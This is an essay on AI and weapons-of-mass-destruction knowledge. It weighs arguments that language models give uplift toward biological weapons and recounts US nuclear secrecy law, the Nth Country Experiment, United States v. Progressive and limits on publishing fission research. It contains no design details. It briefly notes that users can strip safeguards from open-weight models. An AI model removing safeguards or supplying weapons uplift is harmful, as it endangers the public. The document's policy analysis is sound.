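# Weapons knowledge held by specialists and governments, and its spread through AI systems

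## The argument that AI spreads weapons knowledge

Very few people know how to make a weapon of mass destruction (a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon), because governments keep part of the knowledge secret by law and much of the rest, though published in journals and textbooks, is useful only to people with years of training. Since about 2023, AI developers, biosecurity researchers and governments have argued over whether large language models (AI programs that learn from huge bodies of text and answer questions in ordinary language) weaken these barriers, and by how much.

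The dispute uses several specialist terms. Dual-use knowledge serves both legitimate purposes and weapons making. Most of the biology at issue is dual-use because medicine needs it too. Explicit knowledge is what one person can write down and another can follow from the page. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. The Belfer Center's 2026 report *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* gives the example of using a micropipette, a hand tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, which now include at least a search engine. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine its answers) and run the model without the developer's supervision. The *International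 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, notes that users can remove many of the safeguards from such models.

### The four premises

Stripped down, the argument that AI spreads dangerous capability runs like this:

1. Few people know how to make weapons of mass destruction.
2. Secrecy and long training keep it so.
3. Lack of knowledge holds back some people who would use such a weapon.
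4. Language models remove that lack.

If all four premises hold, some people who want to cause mass death but cannot will become able to. The argument is older than language models, but its earlier versions depend on different premises.

### From Joy to Amodei

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an early version of this argument in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) pointed out that building nuclear weapons had required highly protected information and raw materials that were close to unobtainable, and that biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," Joy wrote, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".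 The destruction could reach a mass scale through self-replication, since an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can copy itself. The argument rests on materials and facilities no longer being scarce, which would leave knowledge as the only thing to guard.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, metal and glass would be enough. In his scenario the discovery can't be kept secret, because other physicists make it independently, employees leak it and spies carry it abroad. Once anyone can build a bomb, people start destroying cities, because among millions of people there is always a small fraction who would do so out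 of hatred, delusion or curiosity, even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom calls this group the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom argues that the more harm a weapon could do in one use, the harder it must be to make if civilization is to survive. He compares two weapons, each of which five semi-skilled people could make in a year. Civilization might well survive if the weapon were one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, but would probably be destroyed within a few years if it were a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release. He leaves open whether any such technology exists or will exist.

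Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, brought language models into the argument in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). Anthropic had spent six months studying the matter with biosecurity experts. Amodei said that certain steps in the misuse of biology involve knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that models at the time could fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

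*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Dario Amodei published in January 2026, argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that people with one may be less likely to have the other. Someone able to release a plague is probably a highly educated biologist with a career and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers can carry out a shooting but not much more. A model that made everyone as capable as the biologist would give that ability to people who have the motive. Amodei has in mind a model that guides someone interactively over weeks or months, much as technical support staff talk a customer through a repair.

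Amodei's essay quotes Joy at length but replaces with an ellipsis the sentence in which Joy wrote that knowledge alone would be enough. Amodei's argument does not depend on that sentence. He argues that advances in molecular biology have already made materials easier to get, that the work still takes enormous expertise, and that a model could supply that expertise. This claim is much weaker than Joy's and easier to defend.

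Amodei's 2023 forecast concerned what models could do without safeguards, so the lack of a subsequent AI-assisted biological attack does not refute it. In 2026 he wrote that, by Anthropic's measurements, models of mid-2025 might already be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon. This assessment falls slightly short of his forecast and relies on his own company's tests.

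### Where the two sides disagree

The premise that few people know how to make such weapons depends on what counts as knowing. Amodei recalls that sceptics in 2023 said everything necessary was already on Google, which would mean that the explicit knowledge was never scarce and a model had little to add. He replies that the sceptics' claim was never true, because genomes can be freely downloaded but certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how cannot.

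Sceptics can accept that long training keeps the number of specialists small. If years of laboratory work separate a virologist from a layman, a program that produces text may barely narrow the gap. Sceptics also point to obstacles other than knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and the execution of complex procedures as serious barriers for novices. The Belfer Center report, by contrast, argues that technology and the internet have been making tacit knowledge less important for decades, and that AI will probably speed this up, although it would not immediately replace hands-on expertise entirely.

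It is also unclear whether ignorance is what stops people. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups are becoming more destructive, and said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or anything else on the usual list. Amodei says the "best objection" to his own view is a related one, that people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for a project of many months, may not want to infect themselves, and may prefer violence that suits their fantasies. He answers that this is flimsy protection, because motives change, ideologically driven terrorists do have patience (he cites the hijackers of 11 September 2001), and the wrong motive "only has to materialize once". He would still bet against an attack happening the moment one becomes widely possible.

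Hanson's complaint is fair but limited. The absence of a trend is weak evidence about an event that nobody expects to see more than once or twice, and it is little help in predicting what a new tool will do.

Most of the published argument has been about whether models supply knowledge that attackers lack. Early warnings often left out the comparison needed to establish uplift. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) examined one, a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, and found no comparison with what an attacker could learn from the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully add to what internet access already gave, and cited a US commission on biotechnology that had reached the same view in January 2024. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones behind both judgements. In February 2026, Bengio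 and colleagues found that models can now provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and that newer studies suggest they help more than the internet alone, though their effect on actual risk remains very uncertain. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also argued, in a point that has held up better, that information is only one part of the chain that leads to harm, and that nobody had shown in detail how better information changes the odds along the whole chain.

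### Three bodies of knowledge, three kinds of actor

"Weapons knowledge" covers different kinds of material. Some is classified, meaning a government restricts it by law to people with a clearance and a need to know. Some is public but usable only by specialists. Some is public and plain enough for an ordinary reader to act on.

Nuclear weapons knowledge is largely classified. Governments ran the first bomb projects as secret military work, and in the United States a special legal category, Restricted Data, still covers the results. Warhead designs have few peaceful uses, so keeping them secret hinders the rest of science comparatively little. Building a weapon also requires fissile material, which is hard to get whether or not the designs are secret.

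Universities, hospitals and drug companies produce most biological knowledge, and they publish it because other people need the results to treat and prevent disease. Three linked public databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, hold the genetic sequences of viruses along with details such as the host species and the place and date of the sample. A state could hardly classify all this now without seriously harming medicine. Because people need training to understand most of this knowledge and further training to use it, it is largely open to everyone but usable by specialists.

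Bostrom's easy bomb is a hypothetical weapon of mass destruction whose instructions anyone could follow. The main worry about language models is that they make biological knowledge easier to follow by explaining, selecting and correcting what is already in print. A model trained only on public text has no classified documents to repeat, but it might still help someone work out part of what they contain.

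A user's training matters as much as the question they ask. A novice is a person without training in the relevant field, though studies draw that line in different places. Amodei's example, a graduate in another science, is a fairly capable novice. Trained scientists start much further ahead. Bruce Ivins, the US biodefence researcher whom Amodei and the Belfer Center report both name as the probable or possible perpetrator of the 2001 anthrax attacks, already had the skills and the laboratory. But training does not guarantee success. Seiichi Endo, of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had studied virology at Kyoto University, and Amodei notes that his attempts to produce anthrax and Ebola failed.

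States have their own laboratories, staff, money and secrets, so a model mainly saves them time. Amodei worries less about states on this issue than about small actors, because when destruction is easier than defence, the danger comes from the most numerous attackers. Bengio and colleagues say it is still debated whether AI helps novices more than people who already have expertise.

### A model of expected successes

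A little arithmetic helps to show what the two sides are really disagreeing about. The number of successful attacks to expect over some period is

expected successes = number of people × chance that each tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

and the chance that an attempt succeeds is itself a product:

chance of success = knowledge × materials × practical skill

Here "knowledge" is the chance that the person has or finds the necessary information, "materials" is the chance that they then obtain what the work requires, and "practical skill" is the chance that they then carry it out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a fuller version for biological attacks, in which risk is the number of attacks a year, times the chance that an attack gets through every stage, times the harm a successful attack does. The probability for each stage assumes success at all the earlier ones and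 depends on the kind of actor. Assuming earlier success matters because the stages are not independent, since a team skilled in laboratory work will tend to get through several of them.

The numbers in this example are invented. If each of a million people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making an attempt within ten years, the expected number of attempts is ten. The table compares two imaginary worlds before and after AI makes knowledge perfect in both.

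| | World where knowledge is scarce | World where materials and skill are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in ten years | 10 | 10 |
| Knowledge, before AI | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Materials | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Practical skill | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected successes, before AI | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected successes, with knowledge at 1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Before AI, both worlds face the same risk, about one successful attack every two hundred years. Perfect knowledge multiplies that risk by fifty in one world and by two in the other, because the knowledge factor starts at 0.02 in the first and 0.5 in the second and cannot exceed 1. The rarity of past attacks fits both worlds equally well, so it cannot settle the argument, but evidence about why past attempts failed would distinguish between them.

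The example changes only knowledge, which may make the sceptic's case look stronger than it is. Suppose the model's advice also raises practical skill from 0.1 to 0.4 in the world where materials and skill are scarce. Expected successes there rise to 0.4, eight times the starting figure. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about an AI tool for biology, relies on a similar mathematical result by Sandberg and Nelson (2020). If attackers and attacks follow a power law (very many small ones, very few large), making several steps easier raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. For novices, then, the effect depends heavily on whether advice on a screen can substitute for practice. For a trained biologist, the knowledge factor is already near 1, so better explanations can hardly raise it.

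The chance that each person attempts an attack may also change. Amodei predicts that people with the motive but little ability would begin to try once ability was no longer an obstacle, as already happens with crimes that need little skill. Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people the idea. If ten attempts became a hundred, expected successes would rise tenfold, whatever the bottleneck.

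Even the small change in the table may be large when measured in expected deaths. If a success killed a million people (another invented figure), the rise from 0.05 to 0.1 would add 50,000 expected deaths per decade. If the weapon killed twenty people, the same rise would add one expected death per decade.

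## How nuclear knowledge is classified, and what outsiders worked out anyway

The United States restricts nuclear weapons knowledge through a dedicated statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress first passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the system up to about 2002, no other US law had set up a programme to restrict the spread of information by then. Presidents regulate nearly all other official secrets, from war plans to satellite photographs, by executive order.

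### Secrecy before the Acts

The classification rules grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the army, gave people only the information they needed for their jobs, a practice known as compartmentalization. Physicists had begun withholding papers on uranium fission before the United States entered the war, and a committee of senior scientists advising the government had already adopted this need-to-know rule in 1940, partly to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets.

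Dividing the work into compartments slowed it. The physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartments had kept the Americans from realising, in the autumn of 1940, that they could produce enough of the right kind of uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who could talk freely to one another, worked this out and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without the delay the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can check that, and Szilard had little patience with the army's rules. But he also said that the idea for one enrichment plant reached J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, only because at least two scientists broke those rules. By the army's own account, that plant shortened the war by a week.

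Physicists outside the project could guess what it was for. Oppenheimer told the Senate he thought every physicist in the country had known a year earlier what Los Alamos was doing, because so much scientific talent had gathered in such a remote place.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government itself published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, soon known as the Smyth Report. It described the basic physics, the project's organisation and its main methods of producing fissile material, but left out how the bombs were built. Groves approved the release partly so that scientists could talk about what was in the book and nothing else. The report confirmed to foreign governments which lines of work had succeeded, and a Russian translation appeared within months.

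The Soviet Union already had much of what Smyth left out. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, came to the United States with the British team, worked at Los Alamos from 1944 and passed the details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence. Need-to-know rules could do little to stop him because his job required access to that information. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two, though it still had to find uranium and build the reactors and plants to process it.

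### How information becomes Restricted Data

The first draft of the 1946 Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress could not work out how to separate the two. One witness told senators that basic knowledge and practical know-how ran into one another "in indescribable confusion". News of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada broke early in 1946, and the Act that became law on 1 August restricted almost all nuclear information.

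Congress named the protected information Restricted Data. Since 1954 the term has meant all data on

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons,
2. the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or
3. the use of that material to produce energy,

minus whatever the government has declassified or moved into another category.

Information that fits this description is secret from the moment it exists, a doctrine usually called "born secret" or "born classified". An official who examines a new calculation decides only whether it has been Restricted Data all along. Ordinary classified information is open until an authorised official decides that it meets the standard in the president's order.

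| | Restricted Data | Ordinary classified information |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | Atomic Energy Act | Executive order |
| What makes it secret | Fitting the legal definition | An official's decision |
| Who may have produced it | Anyone, including a private citizen | The government, or people working under its control |
| Where officials use judgement | Mainly in deciding what to release | In deciding what to make secret and what to release |

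Congress reasoned that a new discovery might be so important that it had to be controlled immediately, before any official knew of it. This was less strange in 1946 than it sounds, because hardly anyone outside the government could produce Restricted Data. The government owned nearly all the fissile material in the country and ran nearly all the nuclear research.

*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* points out that, under this definition, someone without a clearance could work out a piece of Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The Act lets them work it out but forbids them to tell anyone who lacks authorisation. Information about other countries' nuclear programmes also counts as Restricted Data, unless the department in charge and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) agree to move it into the ordinary classification system. Restricted Data is classified from the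 moment it exists, with one partial exception. Research on new ways of separating isotopes (different forms of the same element, such as the two main kinds of uranium) can stay unclassified until it shows a reasonable prospect of producing useful amounts.

For decades the government enforced the rules on private citizens mostly by asking them to comply. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the army, asked the magazine *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges at the commission's request. Under rules issued in 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that privately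 produced information is Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

### Who may see it, and how it gets out

Access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance and a need to know. The 1954 Act led to two grades of clearance, Q for all levels of secrecy and L for only the lowest, Confidential. In 1955 the commission began issuing permits that let companies see data on civilian uses of atomic energy for their own business. Foreign governments can receive some Restricted Data under formal agreements.

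The 1946 Act let the commission release only data that could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security", and almost any disclosure of interest might fail that test. By 1954 Congress wanted private industry to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian reactor technology with friendly countries. Congress changed the test to whether publication posed an "undue risk", which lets officials weigh a disclosure's benefits against its dangers.

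The Department of Energy, which inherited the commission's secrets in 1977, now makes these decisions. When the data mainly concerns the military use of weapons, it decides jointly with the Department of Defense, and the president settles disagreements. The two departments can move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, this data is still secret, but soldiers can see it with an ordinary military clearance.

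Under the looser test, the government released a great deal of information between 1955 and 1978, and some of it helped other countries towards nuclear weapons more than officials had expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to the worry. Officials had always read the Act to mean that they could not restrict Restricted Data again once it was released. So in 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy the power to restrict certain unclassified nuclear information, including weapons data that the government had earlier declassified. The department's regulations exempt documents already widely distributed to the public, for example through a public library.

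The 1998 rules favour openness. Under them, officials should presume that information is unclassified in fourteen subject areas and classified in six, and should not classify information when there is significant doubt about the need. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* questions whether this last instruction is lawful, since the statute makes information secret from the moment it is created and so leaves officials little room for doubt.

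Export rules prevent Americans from freely sharing some unclassified technical data with foreigners, though Americans may hold it themselves. The Department of Energy controls assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, the State Department controls technical data on weapons, and the Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses. Emailing a drawing abroad counts as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign citizen in an American office. All three sets of rules generally exempt published information, so they constrain companies and consultants much more than people who read published sources.

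### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1960 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and intelligence analysts had begun to discuss the "Nth country problem", the unknown number of states that might follow. In spring 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, set out to learn whether a few physicists could design a bomb from open sources. The National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, has collected the records the government has released about the project.

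Livermore picked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from Illinois, who agreed to work on the project half-time. Robert Selden, from Wisconsin, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of them had trained in the branches of physics that weapons designers use, but the journal summary of Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) exaggerates in describing them as "three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge". Dobson had written his doctorate partly on beta decay, a form of radioactivity.

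*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) sets out the rules of the project, whose reports were edited by James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory. The team had to produce a credible design with a "militarily significant" yield, or explosive force, using only unclassified literature. Laboratory staff would run experiments and calculations on request, using only openly known techniques, and would share the results of the calculations but not the computer codes. They were never to volunteer information. All questions and answers went through a committee in writing, because even an informal reaction from staff could have revealed that the team was on the right track. The physicists needed Q clearances to read their own work because any design they produced would be Restricted Data from the moment they created it.

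The laboratory had planned for one year, but the team submitted its final design in December 1966, after about three person-years, almost half of which went into the final report and other paperwork. It had chosen the harder of the two wartime types of bomb, partly because the problem was more interesting. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the result, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a real government might have cared more about speed. Unlike the wartime Los Alamos scientists, the team knew that a bomb could work, and it had access to twenty years of published physics.

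In April 1967 the laboratory told the team to assume that a test had taken place and gave it the results. Government reviewers have blacked out nearly everything about those results, so how well the design would have worked is still open to argument. In *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein called it unwarranted, if not misleading, to cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. In the unredacted parts of the review, Eby and Germain report that Livermore's own calculations disagreed with the team's figures, and that confidence in the expected yield "is unwarranted". The best evidence of success that Wellerstein could find was second-hand. Decades later Dobson told a journalist that Frank had said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein himself guessed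 that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken his case. When Dobson and Selden briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies in 1967 and 1968, Frank told audiences that the experiment had used only open sources and had succeeded, and that both facts were unclassified. A State Department notice of one briefing described "a workable nuclear weapons design". Dobson and colleagues also record that the oversight committee gave the team a party with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". None of this reveals the yield, and a laboratory may judge its own project generously. Still, the most likely reading of all the evidence is that the design would have exploded, though not with the force its designers had predicted.

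The reviewers also blacked out the team's reading list. Every item on it was public and available in a good library, but a list of the right ones, in an official report on a successful design, would save the next team much of its searching.

### A student's paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. Freeman Dyson, a physicist with long experience of government work, supervised the project. The government classified Phillips's paper and made it illegal to distribute, according to Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, an article mainly about whether the Atomic Energy Act covers the output of AI models.

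Phillips described himself as a below-average physics student and reasoned that, if he could design a bomb, "almost any intelligent person could". One Princeton student with an eminent supervisor is weak evidence for that. Phillips also assumed that he had in fact designed a bomb, but his paper was only read and graded, whereas a laboratory assessed the Livermore physicists' work. Wellerstein notes that critics of Phillips's paper and of another homemade design from the 1970s made the same complaint he makes about the Livermore design, that outsiders have no test results against which to correct their calculations. American and Soviet designers trusted their calculations because they had corrected them against a very large number of test explosions.

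People often forget that Phillips wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on the manufacture and use of plutonium. His argument makes sense only if a clever student's main obstacle to building a bomb is getting plutonium rather than working out the design.

### United States v. Progressive

Three years later the born-secret doctrine came before a court. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, read public sources, and written an article for the magazine *The Progressive* called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Hydrogen bombs are far more powerful than the fission bombs of 1945, and five countries had them. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy did not work and kept citizens out of a debate that concerned them. The government sued to stop publication, and on 9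 March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, issued a temporary restraining order.

American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, which means forbidding a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act to try to stop the article. James Goodale, who had been the *New York Times*'s general counsel in the Pentagon Papers case, explained in *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) that under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information, or that it had leaked. It had to show only that the article fitted the definition of Restricted Data and that the publishers had the state of mind described in the Act, which includes having reason to believe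 that the data would injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation.

The magazine replied that everything in the article was already public. The government disputed this, but also argued that even if each fact was available somewhere, the article was dangerous because it set out "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This is the compilation argument, that a combination of public facts can be secret because it can reveal more than the facts do separately.

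In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge accepted the core of the government's argument. He said the article contained ideas vital to how the weapon works that he could not find in the public record. He also held that putting public facts together takes skill, because a writer has to recognise which ones matter, ask the right questions and guess correctly. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the force of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which very few people could have done.

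Warren thought that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a group of talented scientists, so the article would not let anyone make one in a basement. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid blind alleys and build one sooner. As an example, he cited a mistake by French physicists in the late 1930s. They left an elementary step out of their account of the nuclear chain reaction, and nobody in the field noticed for about a year.

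He then weighed the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would damage a constitutional right, which a later court could repair. If he wrongly allowed it, he might open the way to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could repair. Warren called this the "disparity of risk". Put as a rule, it says to stop publication if

chance that publication leads to catastrophe × cost of the catastrophe > cost of wrongly silencing the magazine.

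If the catastrophe is the death of everyone, the expected harm from publishing outweighs the harm of suppression at almost any probability, and the same reasoning would suppress a good textbook. Warren's own findings pointed to a smaller harm, that one more country would get the hydrogen bomb some years early. That is still grave, and it may have been enough to justify an injunction, but he would have had to estimate how many years, and he had no good way to do that. India and North Korea later claimed hydrogen bomb tests, in 1998 and 2017. Both had large state programmes, so nobody outside them can tell whether Morland's article saved them even a month.

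To avoid a ruling, Warren first offered the parties a panel of five mediators, an idea he took from a brief by the Federation of American Scientists. *The Progressive*'s lawyer said its editors would not compromise their right to publish, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren then issued a preliminary injunction, which forbade the magazine to publish or otherwise disclose the article's Restricted Data until a full trial. To his knowledge, no US court had issued such an order against a publication before.

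The injunction lasted about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, wrote to Senator John Glenn identifying the published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he wrote an opinion that the government classified and the defendants could not read. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator, Charles Percy, and a newspaper printed that too. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the government then gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in November.

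A trial judge's opinion binds no other court, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court could rule on whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. Zhang and Henderson still think the case shows how a court might apply the Act. They note that Warren seems to have inferred the publishers' "reason to believe" in harm largely from the harm he thought the article could do, which would make the government's next case easier. The government still holds broad power over private speech, but *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* identifies no other lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply.

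An outsider who reconstructs a secret usually can't tell whether the answer is right, but officials give that information away if they ignore wrong guesses and sue over right ones. The lawsuit publicly confirmed Morland's answer. To win the injunction, the government filed an affidavit from Hans Bethe, whose own article it had trimmed in 1950, stating that Morland's manuscript described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons. Classifying the Argonne letter likewise showed readers that the physicists had picked the right sources.

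### From a design to a weapon

In the model of success as knowledge × materials × practical skill, all three cases concern knowledge. They show that capable people can rederive much of what the government classifies, but it is harder to say how capable they must be. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done what the Livermore team did, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. We also hear mostly about the attempts that produced something, and nobody has counted the students who tried and failed.

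Dobson and colleagues record that the laboratory chose to ignore "the first major technical problem", producing the nuclear material, in the Livermore project, and also excluded engineering and fabrication. Groves had told the Senate in 1945 that getting the uranium or plutonium was the hardest task in the Manhattan Project, harder than building the bomb once the material was available. Even if the project had produced a finished bomb, its makers would have been unsure of it, because confidence in a weapon comes from tests and experienced colleagues. Weapons laboratories themselves can lose that confidence when a generation of designers retires.

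According to an appendix to the Livermore reports, a plutonium plant for the imaginary country would have cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, in 1960s money, and would have employed several hundred people. If it employed 300, the three person-years spent on the bomb design would equal one per cent of the plant's labour in a single year. For a state starting from nothing, the secrecy of the design adds little to the cost of a bomb, but the secrecy of how to make fissile material, which the same Act protects, may add much more. Some of the data that officials later regretted releasing had been released to promote civilian nuclear power.

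A group that steals or buys its material does not need the plant, so most of what remains is design and assembly. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons development, thought after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a terrorist group could possibly build a weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". His own experiment is weak evidence either way because, as Wellerstein points out, the team was working on a state's problem, with a state's idea of a useful weapon, and someone with other aims would have made different choices from the start.

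## How scientists and governments have tried to limit publication

The Atomic Energy Act gives the US government legal control over nuclear information that it has never had over biology or mathematics. Researchers in most fields expect to publish their work. Scientists and agencies that thought a result too dangerous to publish have usually had to ask its authors to withhold it, or rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, such as export control. The best-documented attempts concern uranium fission (1939–40), recombinant DNA (1974–75), cryptography (from 1977) and bird flu (2011–12).

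### Uranium fission

Leo Szilard spent much of the 1930s asking physicists for more secrecy, although he told the Senate in 1945 that the army's secrecy had delayed the bomb. In 1933 he began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. Spencer Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) how Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

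News of uranium fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He told Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that work on it should stay secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Fermi thought being cautious meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the rival group in Paris. By Weart's account, he wrote that physicists should perhaps take steps to prevent publication, that they had reached no conclusion, and that he might send a cable. In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered a more definite letter, in which he told Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. On 4 February Fermi wrote to Paris about other matters and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Lew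 Kowarski, one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, recalled that "we simply published."

In March, Joliot-Curie's group in Paris reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Researchers at Columbia had found the same thing and had just asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers, which Fermi had accepted only because the majority wanted it. Once the Paris note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also thought that if the Americans withheld their results while still able to read Joliot-Curie's, Joliot-Curie would have to agree to withhold his too.

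Szilard and his friends then drew up a proper plan, which the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark. Weisskopf later said, "We knew this was a hopeless thing but we thought we had to try." Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along, as did a group in Washington and the editor of *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly every important American physics paper.

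Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported neutron results from the Washington group. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* gave much the same explanation in 1945, citing a letter in *Physical Review*. This was a weak excuse, since those neutrons were a side effect, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Weart found better reasons in the French team's recollections. The team believed in open science, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose funding for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. They also thought that papers circulated privately in four countries were unlikely to stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. These reasons were fairly sensible given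 what they knew. Physicists then imagined a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, which would not have worked.

The French published their estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April 1939. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German war ministry about nuclear explosives.

The war eventually led scientists to accept the limits on publication that Szilard had failed to secure. In April 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control publication in American scientific journals. Editors sent papers they were unsure about printing to what became the Reference Committee of the National Research Council, and Breit circulated those on fission to a few specialists, who advised whether to print them. Smyth called the arrangement voluntary and very successful. It came slightly too late to stop *Physical Review* from printing a paper in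 June 1940 on a new element made from uranium, and British physicists protested. But most of the important work was still unpublished. Weart lists the discoveries behind the bomb and finds that no single one was its secret. Those made up to March 1939 had been published, but the later ones had not, including the two from spring 1940 that led to the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

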